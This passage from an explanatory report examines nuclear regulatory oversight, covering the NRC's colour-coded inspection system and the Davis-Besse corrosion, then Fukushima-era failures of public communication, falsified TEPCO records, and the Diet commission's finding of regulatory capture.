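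An auditor working for Connecticut, quoted by GAO, wrote in 1996 that the NRC had publicly admitted a failure and that, by not acting more aggressively against Millstone over the years, it had "lost the confidence of the public it serves". This was a judgement rather than a survey result.

### The colour-coded oversight system

In 2000 the NRC replaced its old ratings with the Reactor Oversight Process, which it intended to be more objective and easier for the public to follow. As GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) explains, the system combines performance indicators with inspection findings. The indicators include the number of unplanned shutdowns and the reliability of the sirens that warn nearby residents. Plant owners report the indicators every quarter, and inspectors verify them. The NRC publishes each plant's results online.

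The NRC assigns colours to both indicators and findings, but on different grounds. For indicators, it set the boundary between green and white so that 95 percent of reactors would have been green on past performance, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. The higher boundaries are mostly based on risk, though the NRC set none for some indicators that it could not tie directly to risk data. A green indicator therefore means that a plant compares well with the industry's past performance, not necessarily that its risk of an accident is low.

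For inspection findings, the agency estimates how much the owner's mistake increased the core damage frequency. The thresholds in the table come from the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2020), the part of its inspection manual that describes the method.

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
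| White | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High |

Take an invented example. An emergency diesel generator fails a test, 70 days after it last worked. An inspector traces the fault to a poor maintenance procedure, which makes it a finding against the owner. Nobody knows when the generator broke, so the NRC counts half of the 70 days and adds a day and a half for the repair. That makes 36.5 days, or a tenth of a year. The plant's normal core damage frequency is 2 in 100,000 per year, and analysts estimate that it rises to 6 in 100,000 without the generator. The increase, averaged over a year, is

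(6 − 2) ÷ 100,000 × 0.1 = 4 in 1,000,000.

This makes the finding white. An internal board first agrees on what the owner did wrong, and a panel then proposes the colour. The owner can challenge it in writing or at a public conference before the panel decides. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem. It then sends inspectors to check how far the problem extends, whether the owner has found its cause and whether the proposed fix is good enough. More findings, or more serious ones, move a plant up a five-step scale of oversight. GAO lists a real white finding of this kind in New Jersey, where part of an emergency diesel generator failed.

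The procedure is much clearer than the old Watch List, but the colour still depends on a risk model that few outsiders can check. If being without the generator actually increased risk by three times the analysts' estimate, the finding should be yellow. The Lewis review group had criticised the *Reactor Safety Study* for understating this kind of uncertainty.

From 2001 to 2005 the NRC issued more than 4,000 findings. About 97 percent were green, 86 were white and 12 were yellow or red. Only 156 of more than 30,000 indicator reports, about 0.5 percent, fell outside the green band. The band originally excluded 5 percent of reactors, so plants had either improved considerably or learned to stay within the limits. Although most ratings were green, more than three-quarters of the 103 operating reactors received extra oversight at some point.

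### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

On 7 March 2002 FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, discovered a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, three-sixteenths of an inch thick, still held back the pressurised water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months, but warned that this estimate was very uncertain.

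The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years despite many signs. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers cleaned boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times. Rust and acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors. A FirstEnergy official later said that in 2000 he showed a resident inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The inspector told GAO that he did not remember the photographs and would not have thought them significant at the time.

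All of the plant's ratings from April 2000 until the discovery were green. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and FirstEnergy later calculated that the tube beside the cavity had leaked at about a fortieth of that rate. Inspection reports before 2000 had mentioned leakage, acid and rust. Under the new system, inspectors could report only issues that the agency considered more than minor, and these signs disappeared from the public reports, which then contained less information about the plant's condition than before the reform.

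The NRC's abolished operating experience office might have helped it recognise the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Officials who oversaw the plant said nobody had told them that a cracked tube or a corroding lid could explain the clogged filters. The NRC had known for decades that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and France was already inspecting reactor lids extensively and replacing those with signs of cracking. But in 2000 the NRC stopped inspecting corrosion control programmes because it had rarely done these inspections and other work had taken priority.

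### The decision to let the reactor keep running

In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its tubes, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its reactor's refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down but agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

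The inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He noted that reducing unnecessary burdens on owners was one of the NRC's official goals. He also accused the agency of demanding absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. Inspectors could not get such proof without shutting down the reactor to look. The NRC had only ever ordered one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep.

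The five commissioners called most of the inspector general's findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". They replied in the NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003) that the relevant experts had unanimously agreed that the tubes posed no significant safety concern during the extra weeks. The cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion, and the commissioners thought it unfair to judge the decision by what workers found later.

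This is a good defence of the staff's judgement about the cracks, but it does not address the complaint that others could not check their reasoning. The commissioners accepted that the staff should have documented the decision sooner. GAO found that the NRC took more than a year to give a rationale, and that the lack of records made it impossible to judge whether the decision was reasonable. GAO's consultants included Thomas Pigford, a member of the Kemeny Commission who had defended the NRC against some of his fellow members' criticisms. The consultants found that the agency's risk estimate was badly flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the risk the NRC normally accepted.

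The NRC was more willing to admit fault for missing the corrosion. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) describes a January 2004 memorandum in which a senior official acknowledged an "institutional failure" in the agency's oversight during the plant's 2000 refuelling.

While the reactor was closed, the NRC held regular public meetings in nearby towns to report on its oversight. It let the plant restart in March 2004 on the condition that outside assessors review its safety culture every year for five years. Safety culture means how seriously an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with cost or schedule. In 2006 the agency began to assess safety culture more directly at poorly performing plants, although it had earlier thought this would interfere with management. Some industry officials objected that such judgements would be subjective.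 The problem had not shown up in measurable indicators, but judgements about managers are harder to defend to outsiders, and the agency had faced the same dilemma with the Watch List.

### Evidence on safety and on trust

The industry's averages improved greatly between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, as figures collected by Travers show.

| Annual average per reactor | Earlier figure | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
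| Automatic emergency shutdowns | 5.28 (1985) | 0.49 |
| Significant events | 2.38 (1985) | 0.04 |
| Safety system failures | 3.31 (1987) | 2.52 |
| Workers' total radiation dose (person-rem) | 577 (1985) | 133 |

Automatic shutdowns fell by about 90 percent, a decline too large and steady to be chance. Failures of safety systems fell much less. Most of the figures came from the plants' owners, and the industry averages improved even while Millstone and Salem were deteriorating. The NRC's share of the credit is also uncertain, because the industry's institute was working on the same problems and owners had their own reason to avoid shutdowns that could cost them $300,000 a day.

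No American power reactor suffered core damage between 1980 and 2010, over roughly 3,000 reactor-years. With 95 percent confidence, this record rules out an average rate above about one core-damage accident per 1,000 reactor-years. It is too short to show that the industry met the NRC's benchmark of one per 10,000.

There is much less evidence about public trust. The NRC wanted the new oversight system to maintain public confidence, and in 1999 its public affairs office checked the proposal for fewer resident inspectors for "public confidence implications" and raised no objection. After the discovery at Davis-Besse, protesters chanted that the NRC could not regulate (Schaefer 2002, *Regulating the NRC*). The protest shows that some people distrusted the agency, and public meetings show that officials tried to explain themselves, but neither shows whether the wider public trusted the NRC more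 in 2010 than in 1980.

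## What the Japanese public was told before and during the Fukushima accident

For years, Japan's nuclear regulators and power companies told people living near reactors that their safety was guaranteed. When the government ordered the first evacuation around the Fukushima Daiichi plant on the evening of 11 March 2011, only about 20 percent of the host town's residents knew there had been an accident. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the plant's owner, did not confirm a meltdown until May. A year after the accident, 80 percent of people in a national poll disapproved of how the government had handled the accident.

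### The promise of guaranteed safety

An independent commission created by Japan's parliament, the Diet, asked evacuees what they had heard about nuclear risks before the accident. Fewer than 10 percent remembered anyone explaining that an accident was possible, and fewer than 15 percent had received evacuation training, according to *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012). A resident of Futaba, next to the plant, recalled a lecture at which TEPCO said that nuclear plants were safe whatever happened. When the resident asked the speaker to confirm this, the rest of the audience, many of them from TEPCO employees' families, stared as if the question were foolish.

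The Diet commission found that regulators and power companies both had an interest in keeping up the promise of safety. If they admitted that a plant needed better protection, opponents could use that in court or demand that the plant close. The promise also made it awkward to prepare for an accident, since people might ask why a safe plant needed a larger evacuation zone.

In March 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body that wrote safety guidelines, began to revise Japan's emergency plans, which covered the area within 8 to 10 kilometres of a plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency was preparing standards with a zone of up to 5 kilometres, which everyone would leave immediately, and another of up to 30 kilometres, where officials would plan urgent protection. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated reactors from inside the ministry that promoted nuclear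 power, and it objected to the revision. NISA wrote in April that the discussion could confuse society and make people more anxious about nuclear safety, according to letters described in The Asahi Shimbun's *NISA obstructed adoption of IAEA guidelines for nuclear accidents*. When the Nuclear Safety Commission refused to stop, NISA called it "careless". In August the commission's experts were still looking for ways to adopt the wider zone, but they shelved it in November.

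NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission share the blame for the latter's inaction. The Japan Times' *NISA iced safer nuke evacuation zones* (2012) attributes it to NISA's repeated complaints. But the Diet commission found that the Nuclear Safety Commission also worried that new precautions would alarm residents after so many assurances, and that residents would then become alarmed about a plan to use plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors.

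The Asahi Shimbun argued that under the new standards everyone within 30 kilometres would have received instructions on the first day of the Fukushima accident. This is probably too optimistic, because the earthquake and tsunami badly damaged communications. But local officials would at least have had a plan for the evacuation zone, which grew to 20 kilometres within about a day. The Kemeny Commission had found the same reluctance to alarm the public in American emergency planning more than 30 years earlier.

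### Falsified inspection records

The plutonium plan was already in trouble because of a scandal at TEPCO. In July 2000 an employee of a General Electric subsidiary that inspected TEPCO's reactors wrote to the industry ministry under his real name, reporting that TEPCO had falsified records about cracks at Fukushima Daiichi. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), citing unnamed sources, reports that the ministry asked TEPCO about the allegation the next day and that TEPCO replied within hours that it could not confirm it. According to the article, government inspectors found nothing in September, and on 25 December the ministry sent TEPCO the informant's signed documents and records of conversations that named him. This violated the government's policy on protecting informants.

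NISA took over the case in January 2001 but did not announce the falsification until 29 August 2002. It said it had needed time to protect the whistleblower, although the ministry had given TEPCO his name 20 months earlier. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, an article by a citizens' group opposed to nuclear power, reports that the suspected falsification involved 13 of TEPCO's 17 reactors. NISA said the plants were safe, but the group points out that the agency relied on TEPCO's calculations.

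In its preliminary review of the 29 suspected false reports, NISA found that six might involve breaches of technical requirements and nine involved falsification, neglect or a poor attitude to safety. It put the other 14 down to differences of technical opinion between TEPCO and General Electric. TEPCO found that in some cases its English-language reports mentioned signs of cracks but the Japanese versions did not.

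A month after the first announcement, it also emerged that TEPCO had pumped compressed air into the containment of one Fukushima Daiichi reactor so it would pass a leak test. This was more serious than an unreported crack, because the containment is the last barrier between a damaged core and the public. The reactor had to stay shut for 12 months as a penalty. Fukushima and Niigata prefectures, which hosted all of TEPCO's reactors, withdrew their consent to the plutonium fuel. TEPCO later admitted to nearly 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*.

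### Planted questions and supporters

Between 2005 and 2007, the government held public meetings about plutonium fuel near three plants owned by other companies. An independent panel later confirmed that NISA had asked all three companies to send employees who would express supportive or neutral opinions. At the meeting about the Ikata plant, 10 of the 15 people who spoke or asked questions did so by arrangement with the company, according to The Japan Times' *Panel confirms fix was in at nuclear public meetings* (2011). Chubu Electric told NISA that it could not arrange the questions, but it urged its employees to attend. Boyd's *Japanese Nuclear Agency and Utilities Tried to Manipulate Public Opinion* explains that this left fewer seats for opponents.

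The practice became public in July 2011, after a whistleblower exposed a similar campaign at Kyushu Electric. Its managers had asked employees to send supportive e-mails to a televised discussion about restarting two reactors, without revealing where they worked. Physics Today's *Widening scandal at Japan's Kyushu nuclear firm* (2011) put the number of employees involved at about 50 at first and possibly more than 100. The prefecture's governor then admitted he had suggested such e-mails to the company.

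The panel's chairman, a former senior prosecutor, said that NISA's public relations director apparently had not realised that his requests were inappropriate. If so, nobody had taught him that public meetings were meant to find out what the public thought. The angry meeting in the Middletown fire hall in 1980 had at least shown American officials what residents objected to, whereas officials at a meeting like the one in Ikata could mistake the company's opinion for the town's.

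### The first hours of the accident

The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on 11 March. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, but the earthquake cut off outside power. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment. The plant could no longer remove the decay heat from the fuel. By TEPCO's later calculations, core damage began in reactor 1 at about 6:50 that evening and in the other two over the next three days. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and a large release of radioactive material followed on 15 March.

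The government declared a nuclear emergency at 7:03 p.m. on 11 March and ordered everyone within 3 kilometres to leave at 9:23 p.m. Only a fifth of the host town's residents knew about the accident when that order came. Most people within 10 kilometres learned of the accident from their own evacuation order at 5:44 the next morning, which gave no further explanation. Many expected to be away for a few days and took almost nothing with them. A resident of Okuma told the Diet commission that with "even a word about a nuclear power plant", people could have collected their valuables and locked their houses.

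Some of this confusion was unavoidable. The earthquake and tsunami had damaged the emergency communication systems, and only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors still worked. But the government also enlarged the evacuation zone in stages, so people who had just moved had to move again. In the five towns closest to TEPCO's two Fukushima plants, about 70 percent of residents moved at least four times in the following year.

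Nobody died from direct exposure to radiation, according to Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, but as many as 160,000 people had to leave their homes. By March 2020, Fukushima Prefecture had recorded 2,301 deaths related to the earthquake and the evacuation. Sixty hospital and nursing home patients died in the first month from complications of being moved. Because evacuation was dangerous, officials could not protect people simply by exaggerating the danger from radiation.

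### "No immediate" harm and the radiation limits

Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, repeatedly told the public that the radiation would have no immediate effect on health. In November 2011 he told parliament that he had said this seven times, five of them about food and drink. He had meant, for example, that drinking contaminated milk once or twice would do no harm, even though drinking it for a year might. In *Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards*, Sekiya (2026) notes that Edano chose the words himself and that he was a lawyer, and lawyers commonly use the term "immediately".

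Sekiya defends the phrase as an accurate description of the first days. Radiation levels were too low to make people ill within weeks, but nobody yet knew how much exposure would build up. Over time, people began to hear the phrase as a warning that the harm would come later. The Diet commission found that it gave the public a false sense of security and also caused great anxiety, since the government never produced evidence to support it. It could do both because different people can draw opposite conclusions from the same vague statement. A resident of Minamisoma told the commission that hearing it on television had made people "even more afraid".

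The government then had to decide how much radiation was acceptable over a year. On 19 April the education ministry said that schools could use their playgrounds normally if the radiation outdoors was below 3.8 microsieverts an hour. It assumed that a child would spend eight hours a day outdoors and 16 in a wooden house, where the dose would be about 40 percent as high. Over a year this gives

3.8 × (8 + 16 × 0.4) × 365 = about 20,000 microsieverts,

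or 20 millisieverts, nearly 30 times the Kemeny Commission's highest estimate for anyone outside the Three Mile Island plant.

International guidance allowed 20 to 100 millisieverts a year in an emergency, so the ministry had chosen the strictest level in that range. But Toshiso Kosako, a radiation expert advising the government, resigned in protest on 29 April. He pointed out that very few of Japan's 84,000 nuclear workers received 20 millisieverts in a year, and he refused to accept such a dose for young children. The government later adopted a long-term target of 1 millisievert a year above natural levels. By the same arithmetic, this target equals 0.19 microsieverts an hour, or 0.23 including natural radiation.

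Officials used two figures because one applied to an emergency and the other to normal life. But Sekiya reports that many people took 0.23 as the line between safe and unsafe. The Diet commission complained that the government had announced its limit without explaining the long-term risk or how it varied between groups such as infants and adults.

The distrust also spread to scientists with no ties to the nuclear industry. On 25 March one of the prefecture's radiation advisers gave a reassuring lecture in the village of Iitate, and a few weeks later the government ordered the whole village to evacuate. Critics called such experts "government bootlickers" and listed them on a website.

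### Two months without the word "meltdown"

TEPCO's vice-president, Sakae Muto, spoke of a possible meltdown until 14 March. That day, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of 'meltdown'*, TEPCO reported to the authorities that 25 to 55 percent of the fuel was damaged, based on a computer simulation. Its manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 percent. But at a press conference that day, an official handed Muto a memo and whispered that the prime minister's office had forbidden the word. For the next two months the company spoke only of "core damage", which was technically true but suggested less serious damage than TEPCO had estimated.

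NISA was reluctant to use the word "meltdown", and it replaced two spokesmen on 12 and 13 March after they suggested that fuel had melted. The Diet commission found a record from 14 March in which TEPCO wrote that NISA had banned it from announcing a rise in pressure in reactor 3. The prime minister's office had asked only to see announcements when TEPCO made them.

In June 2016, three lawyers hired by TEPCO reported that its president in 2011, Masataka Shimizu, had banned the word "meltdown", apparently under pressure from the prime minister's office. They found no direct evidence of that pressure and did not interview anyone in government. A later inquiry by TEPCO and Niigata Prefecture concluded that Shimizu had acted on his own. Kano's *TEPCO president gave order not to call 2011 crisis a 'meltdown'* reports that Shimizu had met the prime minister and Edano on 13 March and received instructions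 about sharing information. He decided that the word was vague and might cause panic if TEPCO used it before agreeing on an announcement with the government.

The lawyer who led the 2016 inquiry did not consider this a cover-up, but TEPCO's new president, Naomi Hirose, said, "I would say it was a cover-up" (Daily Herald). TEPCO (2016) apologised for the instruction. Hirose's description fits the evidence better, since the company had an estimate five to eleven times its own threshold for a meltdown and deliberately avoided the word. At Three Mile Island, the NRC had also underestimated the damage to the core, but the inquiries there attributed this mainly to confusion.

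### What the radiation forecasts could show

Japan had built two computer systems to help officials plan evacuations. The first was supposed to estimate how much radioactive material was escaping from a damaged plant. The second, called SPEEDI, combined that estimate with weather data to forecast where the material would go and what doses people would receive. During the accident the first system supplied no data on the release, so technicians ran SPEEDI with an assumed release of one unit an hour. The maps therefore showed where the material would travel but not the actual doses, which were proportional to the unknown release.

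Chino, in *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, compared these forecasts with radiation readings that the prefecture published in 2012. SPEEDI did poorly when the air was almost still, and its hourly forecasts were often off by two or three hours. But it predicted the general movement of the radiation well. At 6:51 a.m. on 15 March, officials received a map that showed contamination to the northwest, where radiation levels rose sharply that evening.

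Many residents of Namie, a town just north of the plant, fled northwest, toward the radiation. The Asahi Shimbun article *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation* describes how the town moved its own offices northwest to the Tsushima district. About half of Namie's residents stayed for a time in areas with high radiation. One resident told the Diet commission that this would remain "a source of fear for my health" for life.

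Official inquiries disagreed about whether the forecasts could have prevented this. The government's investigators thought they could have, but the Diet commission concluded that without data on the release, SPEEDI was not reliable enough for drawing evacuation zones. Chino's comparison suggests that the commission was right about the zones but that the forecasts were still usable. A map without doses could not show how far people needed to go, but officials could have used it on the morning of 15 March to warn people in Tsushima that radiation was likely to reach them.

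On 23 March the Nuclear Safety Commission released a map of the contamination, which its staff had produced by working backwards from radiation measurements. Many people mistook it for a forecast from the first days of the accident that the government had ignored or hidden, but no such map existed then. The government had still held back useful information. Its agencies had been receiving SPEEDI's hourly forecasts since 4 p.m. on 11 March, but residents did not see them in time to use them.

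The limits of SPEEDI do not excuse the delay in evacuating Iitate. Officials knew by 23 March that some places outside the evacuation zone had high radiation levels, but they did not order residents to leave until 22 April.

### Volunteers' measurements

Official readings were scarce at first, so some people measured the radiation themselves. Safecast, a volunteer group formed in the weeks after the accident, attached GPS-equipped Geiger counters to cars. The counters recorded the radiation level and location every few seconds, and the group published the results on an open online map. Safecast's drivers covered far more places than the residents' fixed stations near Three Mile Island, but they usually measured each one only briefly.

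Residents could use the map to check an official figure for their own street, or repeat the measurement with their own instrument. Sekiya considers active measurement in an emergency valuable in itself because it eases anxiety. But the arguments in 2011 were often about whether the annual limit for children should be 20 millisieverts or one, which measuring radiation could not settle.

### How trust fell

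Pew Research Center's *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy* (2012) offers the best comparison over time. Pew interviewed 700 adults by landline telephone between 20 March and 12 April 2012 and compared their answers with those from earlier surveys. The margin of error was 4.1 percentage points.

| Opinion | Earlier survey | Spring 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| The national government has a good influence on the country | 50% (2007) | 12% |
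| The media have a good influence | 33% (2007) | 34% |
| The armed forces have a good influence | 67% (2007) | 89% |
| Disapprove of the government's handling of the Fukushima plant | 69% (2011) | 80% |
| Japan should rely less on nuclear power | 44% (2011) | 70% |
| Worried that they or their family may have been exposed to radiation | 59% (2011) | 52% |

The question behind the fall from 50 to 12 percent was about the government in general, not its nuclear regulators. Five years had passed and a different party was in power, so the accident cannot explain the whole fall. People's opinion of the media, however, hardly changed, and their opinion of the armed forces, which had helped with the disaster relief, improved greatly.

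Pew's questions about Fukushima are more useful, although its first survey took place after the accident had begun. Over the following year, people worried less about their own exposure but disapproved more of the government's response. Near Three Mile Island, too, fear had faded faster than distrust. Unlike Americans after that accident, the Japanese also turned sharply against nuclear power. Most of that change came during the year after the accident, while the press was reporting TEPCO's admission of the meltdowns and the revelations about public meetings, but Pew did not ask people why they had changed their minds.

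In March and April 2012, the Diet commission surveyed the people most affected by the accident. It mailed questionnaires to 21,000 randomly chosen households among the 55,000 in 12 evacuated or partly evacuated municipalities and received 10,633 replies, a response rate of about 50 percent. The questions were mainly about what people had known and when they had left, so the survey does not measure trust. Respondents were also recalling events from a year earlier, and they may have been angrier than those who did not reply.

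8,073 people added comments, which the commission's staff sorted by subject. The most common demand, in 1,120 replies, was for a thorough investigation of the accident. Another 909 people wrote that the government's information or behaviour was unreliable, and 628 wrote the same about TEPCO. These numbers probably understate the distrust, because nobody had asked about it directly. In 482 replies, people recalled being told that nuclear plants were safe and believing that such an accident would never happen.

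## The Diet commission and its finding of regulatory capture

The Diet commission reported to parliament on 5 July 2012. It called the accident "manmade" and concluded that the power companies had captured their regulators, so that real supervision of nuclear safety had collapsed. Officials had asked the companies to explain why plants need not prepare for a long loss of power. They had also accepted a method for assessing tsunami risk that the industry helped to shape, and had allowed earthquake checks to be delayed by more than six years.

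### An inquiry with legal powers

Although the cabinet had set up its own inquiry in May 2011, both houses of the Diet voted unanimously for another, independent of the ministries and TEPCO. This commission was the first of its kind in Japan's constitutional history. Its chairman was Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan. He and nine members started work on 8 December 2011 and had about six months to finish. The members included a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor, a chemist, a science journalist and the head of the chamber of commerce in Okuma, a town beside the plant.

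The commission (NAIIC) could legally demand documents and could ask a joint council of both houses to use parliament's investigative powers against anyone who refused to cooperate. The Japanese edition of its report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, records more than 2,000 requests for material. The commission used its legal power for only 13 items and never asked for parliament's help, because every witness it needed cooperated. The threat of compulsion probably helped, since a private inquiry that relied on goodwill got no cooperation from TEPCO's management.

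The commission interviewed 1,167 people for more than 900 hours and made nine visits to nuclear plants. It also held 19 public meetings, where it questioned 38 people, mainly those who had held responsible posts in the government, TEPCO and the regulators. It broadcast all but the first meeting online, with English interpretation, to a total of about 800,000 viewers, and published the transcripts. The commission hoped viewers would compare the testimony with media reports and judge the causes for themselves. Viewers could see how regulators answered direct questions, even though few could check the engineering. But the broadcasts lasted only nearly 60 hours in total, so most of the interview evidence reached the public only through the commission's report.

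Like the Kemeny Commission, the Diet commission took no position on whether its country should keep nuclear power. It also did not address whether particular reactors should restart.

### How capture worked

The commission said that the companies controlled the agencies that were supposed to control them. This reversal began with NISA's place inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA's spokesman, Hidehiko Nishiyama, defended this structure at first. After a month he wavered, telling reporters that officials had believed "safety will be maintained by the same group that both promotes and regulates", according to The Washington Times (2011). Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018) note in *Examining Regulatory Capture* that the Nuclear Safety Commission began inside an agency founded in the 1950s to help promote the industry.

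The regulators also knew less than the companies. They left many safety measures to the companies' judgement, including preparations for severe accidents, which exceed what a plant's designers planned for. In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission said that these preparations depended on each operator's technical competence and that regulators should not dictate the details. Emergency equipment for severe accidents could therefore be weaker than the ordinary safety equipment it was meant to replace, and might fail first.

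When regulators did consider stricter rules, the companies worked through their lobbying association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. In 2010 the regulators began moving towards compulsory measures against severe accidents. In its negotiating positions, the federation repeatedly listed two aims: the rules must not cause trouble in lawsuits, and they must not lead to backfitting that would keep existing reactors idle.

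The regulators had their own reasons to agree. They had already declared the existing plants safe, so a stricter standard could suggest that they had been wrong and give opponents an argument in court. The commission found that both sides negotiated on the understanding that no existing reactor would have to stop operating. This did not require bribery, because an official who wanted to protect the agency's past decisions would often reach the same answer as a company that wanted to protect its income.

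### The utilities' composition on blackouts

A station blackout happens when a plant loses both its outside power lines and its emergency generators. The Nuclear Safety Commission's 1990 design guide required plants to withstand only a short one. *Long term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (The Japan Times, 2011) quotes a note under which "no particular considerations are necessary" for a long blackout, because workers could be expected to repair the lines or the generators. In practice, plants did not have to plan for blackouts of 30 minutes or longer.

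Other countries were making such plans compulsory, so in 1991 the Nuclear Safety Commission set up a working group to reconsider the guide. Employees of TEPCO and Kansai Electric took part alongside five experts. In October 1992 the commission's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why plants need not prepare for longer blackouts, according to The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012). TEPCO replied that plants would be safe enough if operators controlled them properly, and that emergency power was reliable. Kansai Electric called the risk extremely low. The working group included TEPCO's text in its report, and the rule stayed in force until the accident.

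The utilities' argument worked only if the outside power lines and the generators were unlikely to fail together. In March 2011 they failed within an hour of each other, and the blackout lasted far longer than the 30 minutes the guide had asked plants to prepare for.

This is the strongest evidence of capture in the report, because the secretariat had chosen the conclusion before it asked for the reasons. The Diet commission had to use its legal power to obtain proof after several ordinary requests failed. Haruki Madarame, chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, apologised and said it was inappropriate for power companies to help draft the guideline.

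In its English summary, the commission blamed NISA for the 1992 request, but NISA did not exist then. The Japanese edition correctly named the Nuclear Safety Commission. The summary also misidentified the agency that feared in 2006 that better evacuation plans would alarm residents. It named the Nuclear Safety Commission, whereas the Japanese edition named NISA, which fits NISA's own letters from that year.

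### The tsunami estimate

In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunami heights. Power companies were deeply involved in producing it, and the Diet commission found the process opaque. NISA adopted the method as the standard without examining whether it was valid. When TEPCO applied the method, it assumed that no major tsunami earthquake would occur off Fukushima. In July 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that one of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along the offshore trench, including off Fukushima.

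By 2006 both NISA and TEPCO knew that a wave above the plant's ground level would cut off all power. They also knew that a smaller wave could disable the seawater pumps and lead to core damage if it exceeded the society's estimate. NISA handled the matter in private and kept no records, so nobody outside could discover the problem.

TEPCO used probability inconsistently. It argued that estimates of how often large tsunamis occur were too uncertain for a safety assessment, but it also cited a low estimate as a reason not to build defences.

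The commission did not uncover everything. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* uses testimony and records from later trials to reconstruct how TEPCO dealt with its own engineers. In spring 2008 a contractor used the government headquarters' assessment to calculate a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres, while the site was 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO's civil engineers started studying seawalls and breakwaters, but on 31 July Sakae Muto, then second in command of the nuclear division, decided to keep the old assumptions and ask the civil engineering society to research the question.

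Makoto Takao, a manager in the civil engineering group, testified that he "lost heart". His superior saw the decision as "buying time". In 2009 the engineers proposed a team from several departments to plan countermeasures, and the company rejected that too. The first delay had helped to cause the second, because a colleague responsible for equipment had pointed out that he could hardly ask busy manufacturers to design for an unknown wave height.

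Okuyama accepts that managers may sometimes have good reasons to overrule specialists, but one of the senior managers who had opposed acting on the 15.7-metre figure told prosecutors that he had no particular scientific grounds. Prosecutors had learned these details by 2013, but the public did not hear them until the trials of 2017 to 2019. The Diet commission had legal powers and conducted 1,167 interviews, yet an important part of the story became public only in court.

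### The earthquake checks

Engineers had designed the first reactors at Fukushima Daiichi for shaking of up to 265 gal, about 27 percent of the acceleration due to gravity. After the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guide in 2006, NISA asked every operator to check its existing plants against the new standard. For Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO raised the figure to 600 gal.

In March 2008 TEPCO declared reactor 5 safe in an interim report to NISA. The report covered the reactor building and only seven of the many important pieces of safety equipment, yet NISA accepted it in 2009. TEPCO's reports on the other reactors were just as limited. The final report was due in June 2009, but TEPCO decided internally to postpone it until January 2016.

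TEPCO's preliminary calculations had already shown that the plant needed many reinforcements. By the day of the earthquake, the company had made none at reactors 1 to 3. NISA knew that the work was necessary but treated it as voluntary and tacitly accepted the delay. The final report would also have examined the danger from tsunamis. If it had not been postponed, NISA might have had to confront TEPCO about both the reinforcements and the tsunami danger.

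### Criteria for a new regulator

The Diet commission warned that replacing officials or renaming agencies would not solve the problem. It set five criteria for a new regulator.

| Criterion | What the commission wanted |
|---|---|
| Independent | Separation from agencies that promote nuclear power, from the operators and from politics |
| Transparent | Public minutes of dealings with promoters, operators and politicians; regular reports to the Diet; no operator involvement in decisions; commissioners chosen by the Diet from candidates screened by a third party |
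| Professional | Staff of international standard, exchanges with foreign regulators, and a "no-return rule" against going back to the ministries they came from |
| Consolidated | A single organisation for emergency communication, decisions and control |
| Proactive | Continual reform in response to new knowledge, under the Diet's supervision |

The Diet commission also wanted a permanent Diet committee, advised by independent experts, to supervise the regulator. The Kemeny Commission had proposed making the head of the NRC answerable to the president. In Japan, the cabinet's ministries had contributed to the regulatory capture, which helps explain why the Diet commission turned to parliament instead.

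The commission also recommended that, in a future emergency, the operator handle the reactors while national and local governments protect people outside the plant. The state would pay for long-term health checks and give residents enough information to decide whether to return home. The government would set rules for its contacts with power companies and disclose those contacts, and a body appointed by the Diet would have the right to inspect the companies. New safety laws would apply to old reactors, and the regulator would need criteria for closing those that could not comply. The Diet would also appoint further independent commissions, made up largely of private-sector experts, to investigate the questions this one had left open.

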